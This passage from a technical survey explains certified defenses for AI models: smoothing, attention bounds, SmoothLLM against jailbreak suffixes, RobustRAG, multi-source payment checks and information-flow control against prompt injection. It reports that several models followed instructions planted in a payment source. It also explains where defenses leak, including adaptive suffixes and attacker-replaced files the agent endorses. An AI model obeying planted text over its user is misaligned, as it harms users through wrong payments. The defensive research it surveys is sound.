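$\Psi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Psi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Psi$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two classes, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.64, and a 99% share gives 1.16.

The method works because moving the image by a distance $r$ also moves its cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and for small $r$ the old and new clouds largely overlap. For a given share $p_A$, the share falls the most when the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, in which case it falls to $\Psi(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. As Brau and colleagues explain, smoothing thus enforces a Lipschitz bound. If $p$ is a class's share, $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier, even a discontinuous one.

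The certificate is probabilistic because the true shares are unknown. At 99.9% confidence, even 100 unanimous votes prove only that the share is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is about 1.6. More noise can also enlarge the radius, but it makes the image harder to recognize.

*LipNeXt* reports that randomized smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. Most researchers have therefore tested it on at most 1,000 images. The paper puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%. A Lipschitz network needs one pass and has no sampling error, but developers must train it for certification, while smoothing can use an existing model.

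In principle, randomized smoothing could use a whole agent run as its base classifier, if the run starts from a vector and ends in a yes or no. Certifying one answer would take thousands of full runs, which is impractical if each run sends real messages or spends real money. Even then, the certificate would cover only small changes to the starting vector.

### Word substitutions and small transformers

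Text certificates have to cover changes of wording. If each of 20 words in a review has five acceptable synonyms, there are $6^{20}$ possible reviews, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A verifier can check them all at once by enclosing the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box and passing the resulting ranges through the network. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final ranges, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction. The boxes also contain many points that match no word, so the verifier may fail to certify a review even when no real substitution would change its label.

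Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues published certificates of robustness to word substitutions in 2019, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues developed a verifier for transformers in 2020. Transformer verifiers often use linear bound propagation, which encloses each curved function between two straight lines. For example, on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, $e^t$ lies between the line $1 + t$ and a chord at most about 0.005 above that line. Doubling the interval's width roughly quadruples that gap, so the bounds loosen quickly as the allowed change grows.

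Certificates for larger models, such as those for GPT-2 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover much smaller changes.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how tight such bounds can be for a single attention head. The head multiplies the query by the keys, and both vary. If every coordinate may vary within a range, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, and softmax is not the cause.

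For a list of allowed words, however, the worst case of one head is easy to compute. Let $s_j$ be the score of the word at position $j$, and $h_j$ its value along the output direction of interest. The head's output can exceed a level $p$ exactly when some choice of words makes

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - p)$$

positive. Once the query word is fixed, each term depends on a single position, so we can choose the best word at each position separately. With 20 positions and six words each, this takes 120 evaluations per level $p$ instead of 3.7 quadrillion. If the query word may change too, we repeat the calculation for each of its options. The shortcut works only for one head reading words directly, because deeper layers receive mixtures of many words.

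For continuous changes, Ataei replaces the hard problem with a convex one that keeps track of products of changing quantities together. The test covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 on five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The vector for each token a head read could move by a small percentage of its length. The table shows how much two methods typically overestimated the worst case, as a share of the range over which the output could actually move. One of them, CROWN, is a standard form of linear bound propagation.

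| Allowed change per token | Conic method | CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 64% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 217% |

The conic method took about 22 seconds per head and prompt, while CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds.

CROWN is looser because it bounds each operation separately. If a vector has length at most $\rho$, its squared coordinates sum to at most $\rho^2$. Bounding each square separately allows every coordinate to contribute $\rho^2$, so the bound for $d$ coordinates is $d\rho^2$. This inflates the bound on one curved term in GPT-2's layer normalization by a factor of 767. Ataei predicted a median excess of about 140-fold for the curved part of whole transformer blocks. At the smaller radii, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted.

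Even the tighter method is far from certifying a model's choice of words. It bounds the output of one head, while GPT-2 combines 144 heads with other layers. Also, replacing a token with an unrelated one whose embedding has the same length moves the input by about 141% of that length, compared with at most 1% in the table.

Another approach measures distance in edits, so it can cover inserted and deleted text. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), who bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a text classifier with respect to a form of edit distance. One forward pass then gives a number of edits within which the classification is guaranteed not to change. Such edits are much closer to what an attacker can do, but the certificate still covers only one classification.

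### Smoothing prompts against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give an answer it should refuse. Some jailbreaks append a suffix of odd characters to a harmful request. Small changes often stop these suffixes from working, and SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, relies on this. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and gets a reply to each copy. An automatic judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a reply whose label matches the majority.

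SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the adversarial suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Smoothing images needs no such assumption, because Gaussian noise alone guarantees the Lipschitz bound.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds. They tested two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. For random character changes to one kind of attack on Llama 2, the success rate after $k$ changes was roughly

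$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

This is 30% without changes and 4.4% after six changes, and it never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, under which at least $k$ changes leave the attack with a success probability of at most $\varepsilon$. One altered copy is then harmless with probability at least

$$\alpha = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ changes fall in the suffix}).$$

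For example, if a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, changing 24 characters at random puts at least six changes in the suffix with probability 97.8%. With $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\alpha$ is 0.929, and the formula for ten copies gives a defense rate of 99.998%.

This figure is valid only if $\varepsilon$ holds for each individual suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from success rates over many attacks. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every change and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula still gives 99.998%, but 5% of the attacks succeed no matter how many copies vote.

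The weaker assumption also describes only the attacks that researchers have tested. The threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the random changes during a query. An attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language needs a larger $k$ for the same $\varepsilon$. When SmoothLLM changes consecutive characters, the fitted attack success rate for Llama 2 falls below 5% only after 28 changes, more than the 24 in the example.

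The defense requires the model to reply to every copy, and random changes can damage legitimate instructions. If 24 of 240 characters change, a 20-character file path stays intact in only about one copy in nine. An agent that acts on these copies would often look for the wrong file.

### Answering from isolated documents

Some guarantees limit how far a disturbance can spread, no matter how the model reacts to it. RobustRAG, by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), protects systems that search for documents and answer from them. The model answers from each document separately, and the system combines the answers.

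Suppose a model answers a question separately from each of ten documents, and the most common answer wins. Eight documents lead to "Paris" and two lead to "Lyon". An attacker who replaces two documents can change at most two votes, so "Paris" still wins by at least 6 to 4. In general, replacing $k$ documents cannot change the winner if it leads by more than $2k$ votes. The number of changed votes never exceeds the number of changed documents, so the map from documents to votes has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however sensitive the model is and however long or persuasive the planted documents are.

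RobustRAG applies this idea to written answers and certifies their quality against a limited number of planted passages. It processes each document separately, which requires one model call per document and makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two documents. If most of the documents contain the same accidental error, the vote produces a certified answer with that error.

### Certified payments

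A vote over documents can mislead if several documents come from one source. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the parties an attacker would have to control. It applies this to actions with a few separate fields, such as a payment with a payee, an amount and an account.

The software uses the user's request to set the type of action and the eligible sources, so a planted document cannot trigger a different transaction. The model then reads each source separately. Suppose $N$ independent parties each report a payee and an attacker controls at most $k$ of them. The software accepts a payee only if at least $N - k$ parties support it and no other payee has that much support. Otherwise, it refers the payment to a human.

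If at most $k$ of the $N$ parties are corrupted and the honest parties agree, the true payee has at least $N - k$ supporters. When $N > 2k$, no false payee can reach that number, so the software can always complete the payment. With five parties, one of them corrupted, four supporters suffice. With two parties, one of them corrupted, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot resolve it. Pandey and colleagues also prove that no safe rule could do better, because if two different actions are both consistent with the evidence and at most $k$ corrupted parties, either could be wrong.

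Five models were tested on payments with five sources. In 54 of the 80 episodes for each model, one source contained a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted it, but GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it every time they read the corrupted source. Without the certificate, agents using these four models made a wrong payment in 72 to 100% of the attacked episodes, but with it no agent did.

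But independent evidence is often missing. Of 70,966 people and organizations under sanctions, only about 15% appeared to have three or more independent authorities behind the listing, and about three quarters had one. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three witnesses to their origin, but two of those witnesses depended on GitHub, so none of the packages had three independent ones.

The theorem also assumes that attackers cannot forge a source's identity and that the model reads honest documents correctly. One model reads all the sources, so a systematic reading error could affect every vote. Voting cannot protect a field that only one source reports. If only one source gives the account number, the software needs a trusted list to compare it with. If the amount comes only from an invoice, the software can only check that it is within the limit the buyer authorized. The certificate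 also does not cover whether the user should make the payment.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control limits what untrusted data can influence, even without a second source. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and every result inherits the labels of the data that affected it. If an agent calculates a payment amount from a web page, the amount is untrusted, and the payment tool can refuse it. Labels also spread through decisions. If untrusted text determines whether the program runs a command, the result of that command is untrusted too.

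*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that enforces these rules. An agent written in it can read an email in a separate conversation, so the email's text never enters the conversation that plans the next actions. The language also tracks labels through code the model writes during a run.

Their main theorem concerns noninterference, which means that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted results. Compare two runs whose starting data differ only in parts labeled untrusted. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the probabilities of each trusted result. Each may add up to less than 1, because the software can block a run and some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is a third set of probabilities $\omega$, also adding up to at most 1, with

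$$\mu \le \omega \quad \text{and} \quad \nu \le \omega$$

for every result. It follows that the total variation distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is at most the average probability that a run does not finish. If 4% of runs fail to finish in one case and 10% in the other, the distance is at most 7%. If every run finishes, it is zero, and the attacker's text has no effect on the trusted results.

The proof constructs $\omega$ from an artificial version of the program that skips every calculation that depends on untrusted data. This version behaves identically in both cases and finishes at least as often as the real program. The proof does not use the model's sensitivity, and the bound has no term for the length of the attacker's text or the number of steps in the run.

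Garby and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The proof covers the program that actually runs the agents. This matters because small mistakes in label tracking are easy to miss. They found that CaMeL, an earlier defense of the same kind, labels a variable only if the program executes the command that changes it. If a secret causes the program to skip that command, the unchanged variable reveals the secret but has no label.

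Attacks on the agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in data an agent reads. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the agent's plan for the task would never use. Both successful attacks were among the 423 runs in the remaining third.

Security often makes such agents less useful. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks without its policy checks and 38% with them. The LLMbda agent completed 75% with its checks always on. (There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so these figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more.)

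The LLMbda agent does better partly because it can "endorse" data, or relabel untrusted data as trusted. Some tasks require this, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file. In both successful attacks, the agent was doing that task and the attacker had replaced the file. Once an agent endorses data, the theorem no longer limits the attacker's influence on trusted results, although it still protects secrets. Without endorsement, the software blocked this attack, but the completion rate with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 63%.

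Noninterference also allows mistakes that involve no untrusted data, so an agent may satisfy the theorem even if it misreads its user's instruction and deletes the wrong file. An agent may also satisfy it while writing a false summary of a web page, as long as the summary has the right label. The developer has to label the data sources correctly and place checks in front of every sensitive tool.

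### How the cases compare

The table compares what each method covers.

| Method | Disturbance | Decisions covered | Built for certification | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LipNeXt* | pixel changes of length 0.14 to 1 | one label | the model | the label stays the same |
| Randomized smoothing | pixel changes up to a radius set by noise and votes | one label | added procedure | the label stays the same, with high confidence |
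| Ataei | tested up to 2% of each token's length | none, only one head's output | no | the output stays below a limit |
| SmoothLLM | suffixes that meet the instability assumption | one reply | added procedure | the judge does not find a jailbreak |
| RobustRAG | a limited number of planted passages, with any content | one answer | surrounding software | the answer keeps a minimum quality |
| Pandey and colleagues | any content from up to $k$ parties | one action | surrounding software | the agent uses the true values or stops |
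| Garby and colleagues | any untrusted content | a whole run | surrounding software | trusted results do not depend on untrusted data |

Separate guarantees for each decision can weaken when an agent needs many of them. If each certificate from randomized smoothing has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 certificates is false. *LipNeXt* has no sampling error, but it correctly classifies and certifies only 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14. At that rate, it would succeed on all of ten independent images about 0.014% of the time.

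The payment certificate holds for each payment in which the attacker controls at most $k$ parties, so its guarantee does not weaken as payments accumulate. The noninterference theorem applies to a complete run. Both hold whatever the attacker writes, and neither requires the model to have a small Lipschitz constant. Their developers could define the property using data the software can check, such as a payee's name or a label. A request to "fix this bug without breaking anything" has no such definition until someone specifies what the program must do.
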